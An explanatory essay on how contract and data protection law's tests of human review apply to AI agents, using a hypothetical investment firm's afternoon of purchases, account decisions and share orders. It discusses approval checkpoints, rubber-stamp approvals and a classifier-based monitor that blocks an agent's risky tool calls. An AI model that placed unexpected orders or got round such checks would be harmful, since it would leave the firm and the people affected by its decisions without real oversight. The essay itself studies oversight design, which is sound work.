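# How legal tests of human review shape the oversight of AI agents

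## What is a legal test of human review, and why does its unit matter?

A legal test of human review is a rule whose application depends on whether a person checked or approved something a computer did. Contract law, data protection law and financial market rules all contain such tests. Legislators wrote many of them before AI agents arrived. An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to carry out a task through a series of actions, such as sending messages, running commands or placing orders.

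The tests differ in what a person has to look at for the review to count. This unit of review may be a single action, a decision about somebody, the rules that the software follows, or a whole period of operation. The unit matters because the same behaviour can satisfy a test with one unit and fail a test with another. For example, if an employee approves an agent's plan for the afternoon at one o'clock and the agent places orders at three, the employee has reviewed the afternoon as a whole but not the individual orders.

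### An agent's working session

Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, define agents as systems that combine a large language model, the kind of model behind chatbots, with other software to run external tools. A tool can be a web browser, an email account or a connection to a stockbroker. A session starts when a person types in a goal. The model produces a first step, the surrounding software carries it out and returns the result, and the model uses that result to produce the next step. The cycle repeats until the agent reaches the goal, fails, or arrives at an approval checkpoint, where it must stop until someone authorises the next step.

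The law firm Baker McKenzie, in a 2026 client alert, describes the shift from chatbots to agents as one "from content into conduct". A chatbot produces text, which a person may or may not act on. An agent can make a purchase or send a letter itself, which brings in the bodies of law that govern actions. Agents also take more steps, and Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, observe that they generate intermediate actions and outputs faster than users can meaningfully review them. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) argues that this complicates the EU's AI Act, whose oversight provisions are easier to interpret for one automated decision than for hundreds or thousands of linked decisions within a single task.

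Suppose a small investment firm leaves an agent running from one o'clock to five, with an employee on duty. The agent takes 60 consequential actions in that time. It makes 10 software purchases, accepts or rejects 20 individuals' applications to open an account, and sends 30 share orders to the market. It also takes far more minor steps, such as opening web pages and reading files, that nobody at the firm would want to approve one by one. The purchases fall under contract law, the applications under data protection law, and the orders under financial market rules.

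### Triggers a firm wants and triggers it avoids

A legal trigger is the condition that determines whether a law's rights, duties or prohibitions apply. When that condition concerns human review, it can affect the firm in either of two ways.

In contract law, the trigger gives automated acts legal effect. Under the US E-SIGN Act of 2000, as Baker McKenzie explains, a contract can't be denied validity solely because an "electronic agent" helped to form it, so long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person bound. The UNCITRAL Model Law on Automated Contracting, a 2024 template for national statutes from the UN's trade law commission, likewise covers systems that don't need human review to act, and the UN's explanatory text presents it as a way to enable such contracting. The investment firm wants this trigger to apply to its purchases because, if a software seller tried to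 back out of a sale on the grounds that no human had placed the order, the firm could answer that the law recognises the purchase anyway.

Under data protection law and trading rules, by contrast, a finding of automation brings obligations. If the agent rejects an applicant with no meaningful human involvement, the applicant may gain rights against the firm, and the firm must provide safeguards. If an algorithm determines how the firm trades, the firm may have to carry out testing, maintain controls and notify a regulator. Firms often prefer to avoid triggering these obligations, though a firm that already has the required controls may not much care.

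So the firm could want the law to treat the same software, on the same afternoon, as a valid automated actor when it buys and as an assistant to a human when it turns people down. Cauble (2017), in *Exploiting Regulatory Inconsistencies*, gives a similar example from finance, in which an instrument counts as debt for tax purposes and as equity for a bank regulator's capital requirements. Cauble concludes that such inconsistency is a problem only when at least one regime has classified the transaction inaccurately, because regimes with different goals may have good reason to classify the same transaction differently. On that view, the firm does nothing suspect merely by getting two different classifications, but each one needs to be checked against what the employee did.

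### Actions, decisions, rules and sessions

Under per-action review, a person approves or refuses each action before it happens. The United Nations convention on electronic contracting uses this unit when it defines an automated system by the absence of human review "each time an action is initiated". Under per-policy review, a person approves standing rules in advance and does not see the individual actions. Each standing rule is an instruction to allow, refuse or ask about a type of action. Under per-session review, a person gives one approval for everything the system does in a period or task.

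Data protection law adds another unit, the decision, which does not correspond one-to-one with an action. To reject one applicant, the agent might read the form, run an identity check, request a credit report, calculate a risk score and send a letter, which makes five actions for one decision. If the agent instead uploads a spreadsheet with the outcomes for all 20 applicants, that single action contains 20 decisions, and an employee who approves the upload approves them all with one click. A share order raises the same difficulty on a smaller scale, because one message combines separate choices about which share to trade, at what price and when.

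People can also disagree about where a decision begins. *Is That Your Final Decision?* (Binns and Veale, 2021) examines how Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's restriction on solely automated decisions, applies to processes with several stages. In a review for Jotwell, Hildebrandt (2022) says that perhaps the article's most significant point is that focusing on the final decision ignores earlier automated ones, which shape the choices left to the person at the end. In the firm's case, an employee may have full control over the last step but see only the applicants whom a risk score has already marked as doubtful.

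A rule set in advance can itself be the decision. In its draft guidance *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), gives the example of a business that chooses which payment cards to accept. Software that then accepts or refuses cards only applies a human's decision. The ICO contrasts this with a lettings platform where the system itself decides whether people may rent, by analysing their rental history and behaviour. By the same reasoning, if a firm's rule were to reject every applicant under 18, its staff would probably still be making the decision. If the rule were to reject anyone who looks like a fraud risk, the agent would be evaluating the applicants, however carefully a manager had worded the rule.

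### Four ways to approve one afternoon

The investment firm can arrange approval of its 60 actions in four ways.

| Arrangement | What the employee looks at | Approvals between one and five o'clock | What can stop a bad order at three o'clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| A click for each action | The single purchase, application or order | 60 | The employee's refusal |
| Rules set in advance | The rules, before the session | None, unless a rule requires the agent to ask | A rule that covers the case |
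| One approval for the afternoon | The task or plan as a whole | 1 | Nothing, unless the employee interrupts |
| Review by a second AI model | Nothing, unless the model refers an action | None, unless the model refers an action | A block by the second model |

If each action requires a click, the employee faces a prompt every four minutes on average. Michael and Roesner tried five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June 2026 and found that four relied on frequent prompts at least some of the time. In ChatGPT's chat mode, they found no way to approve in advance the actions that its permission settings covered.

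How much a firm settles by setting rules in advance depends on what the rules say. A rule that refuses any order above a fixed sum decides the matter before the session starts, while a rule that tells the agent to ask only postpones the decision until the session. A firm that wrote only "ask" rules would still need one click per action. For this reason, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) recommends that permission screens show what a rule decides now and what it leaves for later. The firm can also turn a rule into a hard limit, a restriction that software enforces and an ordinary approval cannot lift.

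The fourth arrangement removes the person from routine approval. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* describes a version in which a classifier, a second model, checks each of the coding agent's tool calls and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the product falls back to manual approval. A firm with this arrangement usually has no human review, even though the classifier checks every call.

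### Presence, object and effect

The word "review" can cover three separate questions: whether a person was present, what the person looked at, and whether the person could and did change the outcome. At the investment firm, the answer to one may not settle the others. An employee who sits beside a stop button all afternoon reading a newspaper is present but has looked at none of the agent's work. Another might read every application closely but have no power over the outcome, because a manager has said never to overturn the agent. A compliance officer who capped order size in the morning and then went home is absent for all 30 orders, yet may have changed more of them than anyone present.

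The usual terms for human oversight deal mainly with whether a person is present. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the common definitions: a human is "in the loop" when approving each decision, "on the loop" when monitoring and stepping in on exceptions, and "over the loop" when setting objectives and reviewing aggregate results. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) instead defines a person's position by their causal role. A person in the loop is a gate, because the process cannot produce an output without their contribution. A person on the loop is a switch, able to prevent or change an output that would otherwise go ahead. The screen may look almost the same in both cases, but the employee is a gate if the firm's orders wait for a click and a switch if they go out after thirty seconds unless the employee objects.

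Baum and Laux add that the label depends on how one divides up the process. In their example, a car needs the driver's confirmation to change lanes but chooses its own route unless the driver overrides it, so the driver is a gate for lane changes and a switch for the route. The same is true of the single approval for the afternoon. The employee who gives it is a gate for the session, because nothing would happen without it, but at most a switch for the order sent at three o'clock. We therefore can't say whether a human was "in the loop" without specifying the unit.

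A person can also be a gate and do the job badly. Baum and Laux point out that having to click "approve" for every decision does not make someone an overseer if they click without judgment. A well-prepared person with a working switch may protect people better. Baum and Laux read the wording of Article 22 as a test of presence, in contrast to the AI Act's demand for effective oversight. Data protection regulators interpret it as requiring more. The ICO, working from the UK's version of the rule, expects reviewers to have the authority to alter the decision and the training to understand the system, to consider the relevant data, and to act before the decision takes effect. Meaningful human involvement in this sense means that the reviewer has the authority, information and time to change the outcome, and uses them. A reviewer who uses all three can still agree with the agent.

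### The click that changes nothing else

Suppose the firm begins with the second AI model as its only reviewer, and its lawyers warn that the 20 account decisions are automated. The firm adds an "approve" button. The agent prepares the same 20 outcomes, the employee clicks the button for each after about three seconds, and every applicant receives the same answer as they would have before. If the legal trigger depends only on the click, one minute of work has taken the firm outside the scope of the rule. The firm has probably lost nothing under contract law either, because a purchase that an employee has clicked through is an ordinary electronic contract.

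Legal scholars call the general practice regulatory arbitrage. Victor Fleischer describes it as restructuring a deal to exploit a gap between the deal's economics and its regulatory treatment (abstract in TaxProf Blog, 2010). Partnoy (2019), in *The Law of Two Prices*, similarly contrasts a transaction's economic substance with its legal treatment. The approval button is an easy variant because the firm changes only the screen.

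*Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from the Spanish data protection authority (AEPD), repeats the EU guideline that an organisation cannot escape Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement", and that someone who routinely applies automatic profiles without influencing the result does not count as human involvement. On paper, then, the three-second click fails under data protection law. The worry would be justified more widely only if some triggers depend just on whether a person approved, in their wording or in how officials enforce them, and people working under those triggers approve without looking.

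An approval of that kind is a rubber-stamp approval, one given without an examination that could have led to refusal. A high approval rate does not prove rubber-stamping, because a careful employee would approve all 60 of the agent's actions if all 60 were sound. Baum and Laux make the related point that a watchful overseer's vigilance counts even if the overseer never intervenes, because the overseer would have responded to a defective output. The careful employee and the careless one therefore differ in what each would have done with a bad order, and a log with 60 entries marked "approved" does not record that.

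Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, is one cause of rubber-stamping. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) divides the errors it produces into commission, where people follow wrong advice, and omission, where they miss a problem that the machine did not flag. At the investment firm, the employee makes an error of commission by approving a wrongful rejection that the agent recommends. An error of omission occurs when the agent attaches no warning to an order ten times the usual size and the employee takes the lack of a warning as clearance. Other causes have little to do with trust in machines. Mitchell and colleagues describe approval fatigue, in which users who face repeated prompts stop paying close attention to what they approve. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) also distinguishes automation bias, a behaviour of individuals, from the institutional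 pattern that the scholar Ben Green identified in 2022, in which governments' human-oversight policies for algorithms themselves function as rubber stamps. An employee who does not particularly trust the agent may still approve all 20 applications unread if the firm allows one minute for the batch.

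## When does contract law say that a computer acted without a person?

Most of the contract rules on automated purchases were written with stock-control programs that reordered parts and websites that took orders without staff in mind. *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, by the law firm Proskauer, bases its analysis on three US statutes: the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), the federal E-SIGN Act and the Uniform Commercial Code, which covers sales and other commercial dealings. The UN's 2005 convention on electronic contracting covers contracts between parties in different countries. UETA, E-SIGN and the convention all define automation by the absence of human review, but in different words.

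### Four phrases about review

Article 4(g) of the United Nations convention defines an "automated message system" by whether a person reviews the individual action, "each time an action is initiated or a response is generated". This wording leaves some doubt about partial review, such as when the investment firm's employee approves seven of the agent's ten software purchases and never sees the other three. Under the explanatory note published with the convention, a system may be only semi-automated, with some steps that require a person, as long as at least one of the systems in the deal can complete its task without human review. The convention therefore still protects the three purchases that the employee didn't see.

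E-SIGN's definition of an "electronic agent", in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, also specifies timing: there must be no review or action by an individual "at the time of the action or response". A manager who approved purchasing rules in the morning has not reviewed a 3 p.m. purchase at the time it is made, and neither has an employee who approved the afternoon's plan at 1 p.m. A click to approve the purchase a few seconds beforehand presumably does count. The definition sets no limit on the gap between review and action, so it is less clear whether an employee's approval still counts if the agent then holds the purchase for two hours until the price falls.

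The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws approved the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (UETA, 1999) as a template for state legislatures. UETA defines an "electronic agent" as a program that someone uses to act independently "without review or action by an individual", but the definition doesn't specify when that review or action must be absent. According to the official comment, an electronic agent can act within its programming once a party has activated it, "without further attention of that party". Only attention after activation matters, so approving rules or a plan beforehand doesn't change the agent's status. If earlier involvement counted, the definition might cover almost nothing, since somebody always wrote the program or switched it on.

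UETA's other definition applies to the transaction rather than the software. A transaction is "automated" if at least one party's acts or records are "not reviewed by an individual in the ordinary course". The test depends on what the party routinely does, so if a firm normally leaves purchases to its software agent, a purchase is probably still automated even if an employee happens to look at it.

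A transaction also meets the definition when only one side is automated. In the comment's example, a car maker's computer sends an order to a supplier, whose employee reads and accepts it. The UN's explanatory note uses nearly the same example, with a factory as the buyer.

For a software purchase that the firm's agent makes at three o'clock, the four definitions give these results:

| Definition | What a person would have to review | After one approval for the whole afternoon | After a click on each purchase |
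|---|---|---|---|
| Convention, "automated message system" | Each action | Automated | Not automated on the firm's side |
| E-SIGN, "electronic agent" | The action, when it happens | Automated | Not automated on the firm's side |
| UETA, "electronic agent" | What the program does after activation | Automated | Not automated on the firm's side |
| UETA, "automated transaction" | Both sides' acts or records, as a matter of routine | Automated | Automated if the seller's side is |

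In the last column, the employee's click is assumed to count as a review. None of the four definitions sets a standard for how carefully a person must look.

### What the label does

The main consequence of the label is that the contract is still valid. Under article 12 of the convention, a court can't refuse to enforce a contract on the sole ground that nobody reviewed each of the system's actions or the resulting contract. Under section 14 of UETA, two electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of" what they did. The drafters wanted to remove the argument that a contract needs human intention at the moment of agreement. In the official comment, they answer that the intention comes from programming and using the machine.

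These provisions remove one objection and leave the rest of contract law unchanged. A buyer can still plead fraud or mistake. UETA applies only between parties who have agreed to deal electronically, although their conduct can show that agreement. The convention excludes purchases for personal or household use and transactions on a regulated exchange, so it would not cover share orders that the firm's agent sends to a stock exchange. Parties can also opt out of the convention entirely.

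A valid contract needs parties, so the law must also attribute the computer's action to someone. The comment to section 9 of UETA gives the example of a buyer who types one purchase order, an authorised employee who types another, and the buyer's computer, which issues a third when stock reaches a set level. The law attributes all three orders to the buyer, even if nobody approved the third. The UN's note likewise attributes a system-generated message to the person or company on whose behalf the system runs. Payment law separately determines whether the firm also authorised the payment.

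Lawyers disagree about whether to go further and treat the software like a human sales agent. UNCITRAL, the UN's trade law commission, rejected the analogy in its work on electronic commerce. It concluded that principles of agency law, such as limits on liability for an agent's faulty behaviour, could not apply to a machine. In 2026, however, the law firm Baker McKenzie drew on two concepts from agency law: actual authority, which the principal grants, and apparent authority, which arises when the principal leads others to believe that the agent may act. The firm suggested looking at the permissions, credentials and instructions that a company gave its AI agent, and at how the company presented the agent to others.

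The choice could matter if the investment firm told its agent to spend at most $5,000 and the agent spent $50,000. If the agent is a tool, the firm has placed a $50,000 order, but if agency principles apply, the firm can argue that the agent exceeded its authority. It would probably still lose against a seller who saw only a working account and had no way to know of the limit. E-SIGN leaves courts more room here, because its protection depends on the action being "legally attributable" to the person whom the contract would bind. UETA's drafters wrote in 1999 that software might one day "act autonomously, and not just automatically", and that courts could then interpret the definition of an electronic agent accordingly.

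### One mistaken order

The label also gives some people a right to undo a mistake. Suppose the firm's employee, working without the agent, wants 10 software licences but types 100 into the seller's automated order page. The page accepts the order at once and offers no chance to change it.

Some legal systems let a party escape the consequences of a mistake only by showing that the other side knew or should have known of it. According to the United Nations note, this is almost impossible to show when the other side is an automated process. Article 14 of the convention and section 10 of UETA therefore provide a special remedy for a person who makes an error while dealing with someone else's automated system, if the system gave no opportunity to correct the error.

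Under the convention, the firm must notify the seller as soon as possible after learning of the error, and must not have used or received any material benefit from the goods or services. UETA's conditions are similar, but the individual must also take reasonable steps to return what arrived, or to destroy it if the seller says to. The convention gives the right to the business the employee was acting for, while UETA gives it to "the individual", and the parties can't remove UETA's right by agreement.

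The convention's remedy is to withdraw the part of the message that contains the error, in this case the number 100. The firm has no right to replace it with 10. UNCITRAL considered and rejected a right to correct errors, partly because of the cost to those who run the systems. An order with no quantity is usually too vague to form a contract, so the whole order would probably fail and the employee would have to place a new one.

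For software, the remedy may not last long. The official commentaries on both texts warn that access to information can itself be a benefit that the recipient cannot give back. If the seller's system delivers the program and all 100 licence keys immediately, the seller can argue that the firm lost the remedy before the employee noticed the extra zero.

Now suppose the seller's page does show a confirmation screen, which repeats the order for 100 licences, and the employee clicks "confirm" without reading it. The firm loses the special right because the system gave the employee a chance to correct the error, and it does not matter that the employee did not use it. The firm has to rely on the general law of mistake or whatever the contract provides.

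The result is the same if the employee correctly asks the firm's AI agent for 10 licences and the agent orders 100, because both special rules cover only errors by human beings. UETA's comment calls the agent's mistake a "system error". If the parties had agreed on a procedure for detecting errors and only the firm followed it, the firm may be able to avoid the order. Otherwise, the law of mistake applies again.

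The case is harder when the agent drafts an order for 100 and the employee approves it on the firm's own screen. UETA's rule requires an error that the individual makes in dealing with another person's electronic agent, but this employee was dealing with the firm's. The convention's wording is a little more open, since it covers an input error in a message exchanged with the other party's system. The note includes people who say they hit "Enter" or clicked "I agree" by accident, so an accidental click might qualify. Failing to notice the wrong number probably wouldn't, because the employee meant to approve the order and didn't check it.

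Buyers who delegate to an agent, including consumers, can therefore lose a protection they would have had if they had placed the order themselves. Someone who personally types the wrong quantity has a right under section 10 if the seller offered no chance to correct it, but that right doesn't apply if their agent makes the error. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* points out that UETA suggests an AI agent's purchases for a consumer can be valid, and raises the question of who is responsible when the agent buys the wrong thing.

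### The Model Law and the word "necessary"

The Model Law on Automated Contracting, which UNCITRAL adopted in July 2024 and published with an official guide (UNCITRAL, 2025), defines an automated system as a computer system that is "capable of" acting without "the necessary review or intervention" by a human being. Unlike the older definitions, which describe a program that someone uses without review, this one doesn't depend on whether a person reviewed a particular purchase.

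Paragraph 28 of the guide explains that the word "necessary" is meant to avoid any implication that a system stops being automated solely because it is subject to human oversight. Without that explanation, the phrase might seem to describe a system that skips a review it ought to have had. If the firm's employee clicks on all ten purchases, the agent can still be an automated system, because it could have made them without the clicks. UETA's comment had already used the word "capable" in 1999, but only to explain a definition that depended on the absence of review.

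It is unclear whether the definition covers a system that a firm has configured so that no order can be sent without a click. If a court examines the system as configured, the click is necessary and the system may fall outside the definition. If the court instead examines the underlying agent, which would run with that setting off, the system stays inside. The guide rules out the argument that oversight alone excludes a system, but doesn't say which version of the system to examine. Any future law that relied on capability for a more demanding purpose would have to settle this.

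The answer matters little under the Model Law itself. Article 5 repeats the rule that a contract, or an action connected with one, doesn't lose its validity merely because nobody reviewed it. UNCITRAL chose the word "action" over "decision" to avoid suggesting that software has a will of its own. An action can be any operation a party may wish to rely on, and the guide's examples include an insurer's automated rejection of a claim. Article 2 leaves data protection law, consumer law and AI regulation unaffected, so the insurer couldn't use article 5 to answer a complaint under any of them.

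Article 7 attributes an action according to any procedure the parties have agreed on. If they haven't agreed on one, the action is attributed to the person who uses the system to carry it out. The drafters had in mind systems that a third party runs and the user barely controls, which describes most AI agents that businesses rent from a technology company. To identify the user, a court can consider who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited from the action, among other factors. The user doesn't need to have known about the system's individual operations, and an unexpected outcome is not by itself a reason to deny attribution. Attribution doesn't settle liability, which other law governs.

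### When nobody expected the purchase

Article 8 is for cases where attribution alone would be harsh on the user. It prevents the other party from relying on an automated action if the party to which the law attributes the action could not reasonably have expected it, and the other party knew or should have known that the first party didn't expect it. The article is optional because some participants in the drafting thought existing law was enough and worried that a special rule would interfere with it.

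Suppose the investment firm has 12 staff and asks its agent to renew 10 licences, but the agent orders 1,000. The firm would argue that nothing in its instructions or past orders made the purchase foreseeable. A court would judge this objectively, from the nature of the contract, the type of transaction and the parties' earlier dealings. The second condition concerns the seller's knowledge, and is probably met if a salesperson saw that a customer of ten years had suddenly multiplied its order by a hundred. An order for 14 licences would be much harder to challenge, even if the agent had misunderstood its instructions in the same way.

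However, the seller may have no salesperson. UNCITRAL considered adding a rule on how to determine what a party knows or intends when a machine acts for it. One suggestion was to look at how the party designed the system and the circumstances in which it put the system into operation. The drafters left the rule out, so judges will have to decide case by case. When two AI agents trade with each other, the second condition may therefore depend on what the seller should have built its system to detect.

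The parties can also override Article 8 by agreement. A seller with enough bargaining power could use its terms to make buyers bear the risk of whatever their agents order.

### Enactments and court decisions

Every US state except New York has adopted UETA, as Proskauer notes, and E-SIGN applies at the federal level. Maine's *Automated transaction* provision, for example, copies UETA's rule on contracts between electronic agents word for word.

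The United Nations convention entered into force in March 2013 and has spread more slowly. According to the Model Law's guide, the convention was in force in 18 countries in 2024, while more than 30 had put its main provisions into their own statutes. The status table that UNCITRAL (2026) issued in September lists Singapore and Russia as parties and China as a signatory that has not ratified. France, Germany and Japan have not signed the convention.

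The Model Law has no force until a legislature enacts it. One route to enactment is the Commonwealth's 2025 Model Law on Digital Trade, which covers automated contracting, according to the Cambridge International Law Journal. The Commonwealth text is meant to help member states adopt UNCITRAL's newer model laws, according to *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade* in the Canadian legal magazine Slaw. It is also a template, so legislatures must enact it too.

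In June 2026, Baker McKenzie found few US statutes or court decisions that refer explicitly to AI agents, and these tend to hold the people behind the agent responsible. A California statute prevents defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously, though they can still contest causation and foreseeability.

In an early case, an online marketplace sued the developer of an AI browser agent that used customers' accounts on its site. A federal district court granted a preliminary injunction under computer-access laws and rejected, at that stage, the argument that a user's permission to access the site automatically extends to the agent. The injunction was on hold pending an appeal when Baker McKenzie wrote. The case concerns access, not contract formation, but it shows a limit to how far UETA and E-SIGN can help a buyer, because a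 purchase could be valid as a contract even if the agent had no right to use the site.

### Does contract law reward an empty approval?

For the most part, it doesn't. The investment firm's purchases are valid whether or not its employee reviews each one. If the employee clicked to approve every purchase, the firm's side would change from automated to human under the older definitions, but the firm would gain no legal benefit. A log of approvals might help a seller prove that an order came from the firm, but UETA accepts other proof, and a buyer has little reason to create evidence for the seller.

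The error rules are a more serious test because they burden whoever runs the automated system. Under the commissioners' text, a human buyer has a special right to undo a mistake, but only in an automated transaction. A seller could in theory remove that right by paying someone to approve every incoming order, so that a person acted on both sides. Approving the orders unread would work too, at least until a court asked whether anyone had "reviewed" them. But sellers have little reason to do this, because a confirmation screen also removes the right and costs almost nothing.

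Contract law comes closest to rewarding a click for its own sake in its rules on confirmation screens. The seller is protected once the screen gives the buyer a chance to correct the order, whether or not the buyer reads it. Both sets of drafters intended this as an incentive to build safeguards. A screen that repeats the quantity will catch some errors, but many people will click through it without looking.

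Still, this differs from a firm adding an approval button to its own agent to avoid regulation, because the person who clicks is the other party to the deal, and a careless click costs that person, or their employer, money. If the buyer sends an AI agent instead, there may be no person reading the screen. The agent then confirms its own order, and no individual has made an error that section 10 would cover.

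Where a country has enacted article 8, approving an order without really checking it could even hurt the firm. To disown an order for 1,000 licences, the firm must show that it could not reasonably have expected the order. That argument is much weaker if an employee clicked "approve" with the number 1,000 on the screen. A hard limit on order size would have served the firm better, because it would have stopped the purchase, and even having no approval step might have been better. Since the firm generally has to pay for what its agent orders, contract law gives it a reason to check purchases only if the checks are good enough to catch the bad ones.

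## When does data protection law say that a decision was automated?

The investment firm pays when its agent buys too many licences, but when the agent wrongly rejects an applicant, most of the harm falls on the applicant, who has no control over how the firm runs its software. Data protection law therefore gives rights to the person a decision is about, and some of those rights depend on whether a human took part in the decision.

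The central provision in Europe is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. GDPR.eu's *Art. 22 GDPR Automated individual decision-making, including profiling* reproduces the text, which gives people the right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right covers profiling, or automated processing that evaluates or predicts something about a person, such as their reliability or finances. Lawyer Thomas Helbing's *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)* connects this right with human dignity, because the provision protects people from becoming the mere object of a machine's decision.

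Article 22 of the GDPR applies only when there is a decision about a person, the decision is based solely on automated processing, and its effects are serious. If any of these conditions is missing, the rest of the GDPR still applies.

### A serious decision about one person

Of the agent's 60 actions that afternoon, the 10 software purchases and 30 share orders normally fall outside Article 22 because they are not decisions about individuals. Each of the 20 account applications leads to a decision about a person, which falls outside the article only if there is real human involvement in it.

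The Article 29 Working Party's *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017, revised 2018) is the main guidance on how serious a decision's effects must be. The Working Party was then the EU's advisory body of national privacy regulators. Its examples of legal effects include cancelling a contract, denying a housing benefit and refusing someone entry to a country. For similarly significant effects, it cites the GDPR's own examples of automatic refusal of online credit and recruitment without human intervention. Most targeted advertising falls below the threshold, though repeatedly showing high-interest loans to someone in financial trouble might meet it.

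The investment firm's refusals are a borderline case. A refusal is much like a refusal of credit if the account allows customers to borrow, but the applicant loses less if it is a plain share-dealing account that many competitors also offer. The Working Party found it difficult to define the threshold precisely. The rest of this section assumes that the refusals are serious enough.

### When a firm may automate anyway

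Article 22 allows a solely automated decision when it is necessary for a contract with the person, when EU or national law authorises it, or when the person has given explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the firm must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automation must set its own safeguards. Tighter limits apply to sensitive data, such as health information. An agent that reads free-text answers may come across sensitive details even if nobody told it to look for them.

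The Working Party interpreted "necessary" strictly, so automation doesn't qualify if a less intrusive method would be as effective. Its example of necessary automation is a popular employer that receives tens of thousands of job applications and can't practically find suitable candidates without first sifting them with software. A firm with 20 applications and an employee on duty would struggle to meet that standard. It could ask every applicant for explicit consent, but involving a person in the decision may look easier.

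In *2017* (2017), its response to the draft guidelines, the UK education technology body Jisc disputed that Article 22 bans anything. It argued that the word "right" did not support a prohibition, and that the draft left unclear which decisions the ban would cover. The Working Party kept its interpretation, and the EU Court of Justice later agreed that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it. The firm must therefore find an exception without waiting for an applicant to complain.

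### Authority and competence

In its EU guideline against "fabricating human involvement", the Article 29 Working Party requires oversight that is more than "a token gesture". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all relevant data. If a person receives an automated recommendation and considers other factors before deciding, the decision counts as human.

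The timing of the human review also matters. In the Working Party's loan example, Article 22 applies when an algorithm decides and the applicant receives the result without any "prior and meaningful assessment by a human". If the investment firm's agent sends a rejection at two o'clock and the employee reads the file at four, the decision was still automated, though the later reading might provide the human intervention that the safeguards require.

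The law firm Allen & Overy complained that all this would add significant bureaucracy. The firm predicted in *WP29 draft guidelines on profiling and automated decision making under the GDPR* that few people would be qualified to assess fully how an algorithm works. That is probably true, but the Working Party asked for reviewers competent to change a decision, which takes less expertise than auditing a model. An account officer who knows nothing about machine learning can still notice that the agent has confused two people with the same name. But if the model systematically underrates people from one district, a reviewer who sees one application at a time may never find out.

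### Uber's symbolic reviews

In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal had to decide whether Uber's human reviews counted as meaningful human intervention. Uber had told several drivers that it was deactivating their accounts for fraud, which cost them significant income, and its staff had no personal contact with them, according to WageIndicator's *April 2023*. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* reports that Uber told the drivers the decision was final, and that they argued no human had meaningfully intervened.

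Uber answered that members of its risk team had looked at the cases. A lower court had accepted this in 2021, but the appeal court did not. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) reports that the judges rejected Uber's "human in the loop" argument because they found that the reviews were only a symbolic act. Uber had also failed to show what qualifications and knowledge the reviewers had. An organisation that relies on human review therefore has to be able to prove that it had reviewers and describe their qualifications and what they contributed.

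In a companion case decided the same day, drivers asked for information about the systems that matched them with passengers, set prices and calculated their ratings, as WageIndicator explains. Uber could hardly have had a person check every match before a driver received it. The deactivations were much rarer, so careful review of each one was at least feasible. An EU directive on platform work now covers such dismissals separately.

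### SCHUFA and the earlier decision

Eight months after the Uber rulings, the EU Court of Justice considered an automated step that came before the human one. In the SCHUFA case (C-634/21), a lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving her credit score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. When she asked SCHUFA about the data behind the score, it told her the score and described its method in general terms, but kept the weight of each factor secret. It also said that the lenders made the decisions and that it only supplied them with information.

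The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, perform or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that lenders refused consumer loans in almost all cases where the applicant's score was insufficient. The Court interpreted "decision" broadly enough to include a calculated probability that someone will repay.

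The court's main reason was to avoid a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, SCHUFA would not have to give the explanation that the GDPR requires for automated decisions, even though it knows how it calculated the score. The lender might have to give one, but generally wouldn't have the information. Treating the score as the decision places the duty on SCHUFA, which can fulfil it.

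SCHUFA changes one of the examples in the Working Party's guidelines, which said Article 22 did not apply when a human decided on a loan using an automatically generated profile. Whether it applies now depends on how much the human relied on the profile. A lender that also examines income, savings and the purpose of the loan may still be making its own decision. If the lender almost always follows the score, Article 22 applies to the score, even though an employee signs the refusal.

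The Court did not set a percentage for "strongly", and how often a lender agrees with the score is an imperfect measure on its own. One lender might check every file independently and agree with the score in 95% of cases because the score is good. Another might agree just as often because it reads nothing but the score. The first lender would probably have refused many of the same people without the score, so it is harder to say that it draws strongly on the score.

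### An agent that settles the outcome early

When the investment firm's agent handles an application, the approval checkpoint usually comes near the end. The employee sees a risk score, a draft letter and a button to approve. If employees almost always follow the score, SCHUFA suggests that the agent made the decision when it calculated the score, before the firm asked an employee to approve the letter.

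SCHUFA concerned two organisations, one that scored and one that lent, and courts might not automatically extend it to steps within a single firm. The gap in protection is smaller there because the firm holds the score and makes the final decision. But a regulator could reach the same result by finding that the employee's review was token. SCHUFA matters more when the firm buys the score from an outside company that decides how to calculate it. If the supplier only processes data on the firm's instructions, the firm normally remains responsible.

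The agent can also settle the outcome by choosing whom the employee sees. Suppose it rejects 12 of the 20 applicants at the identity check and passes on eight. However carefully the employee reviews those eight files, no human took part in the other 12 decisions. Article 22 covers those 12 without relying on SCHUFA, because each applicant has a separate decision, and reviewing one person's file doesn't involve a human in the decision about another.

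The case is less obvious when the agent chooses the evidence. It might search the web, find an article about a fraud conviction of someone with the applicant's name, and write "adverse history found" in its summary. Even an employee who reads that summary slowly and has full authority to disagree will probably reject the applicant. The Working Party's advice to consider all the relevant data implies that the employee should be able to open the article.

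The firm could keep such a decision human by letting the employee see the application before the score, or by requiring a separate look at the facts that led to a rejection. A second approval button at the end would not change the earlier steps.

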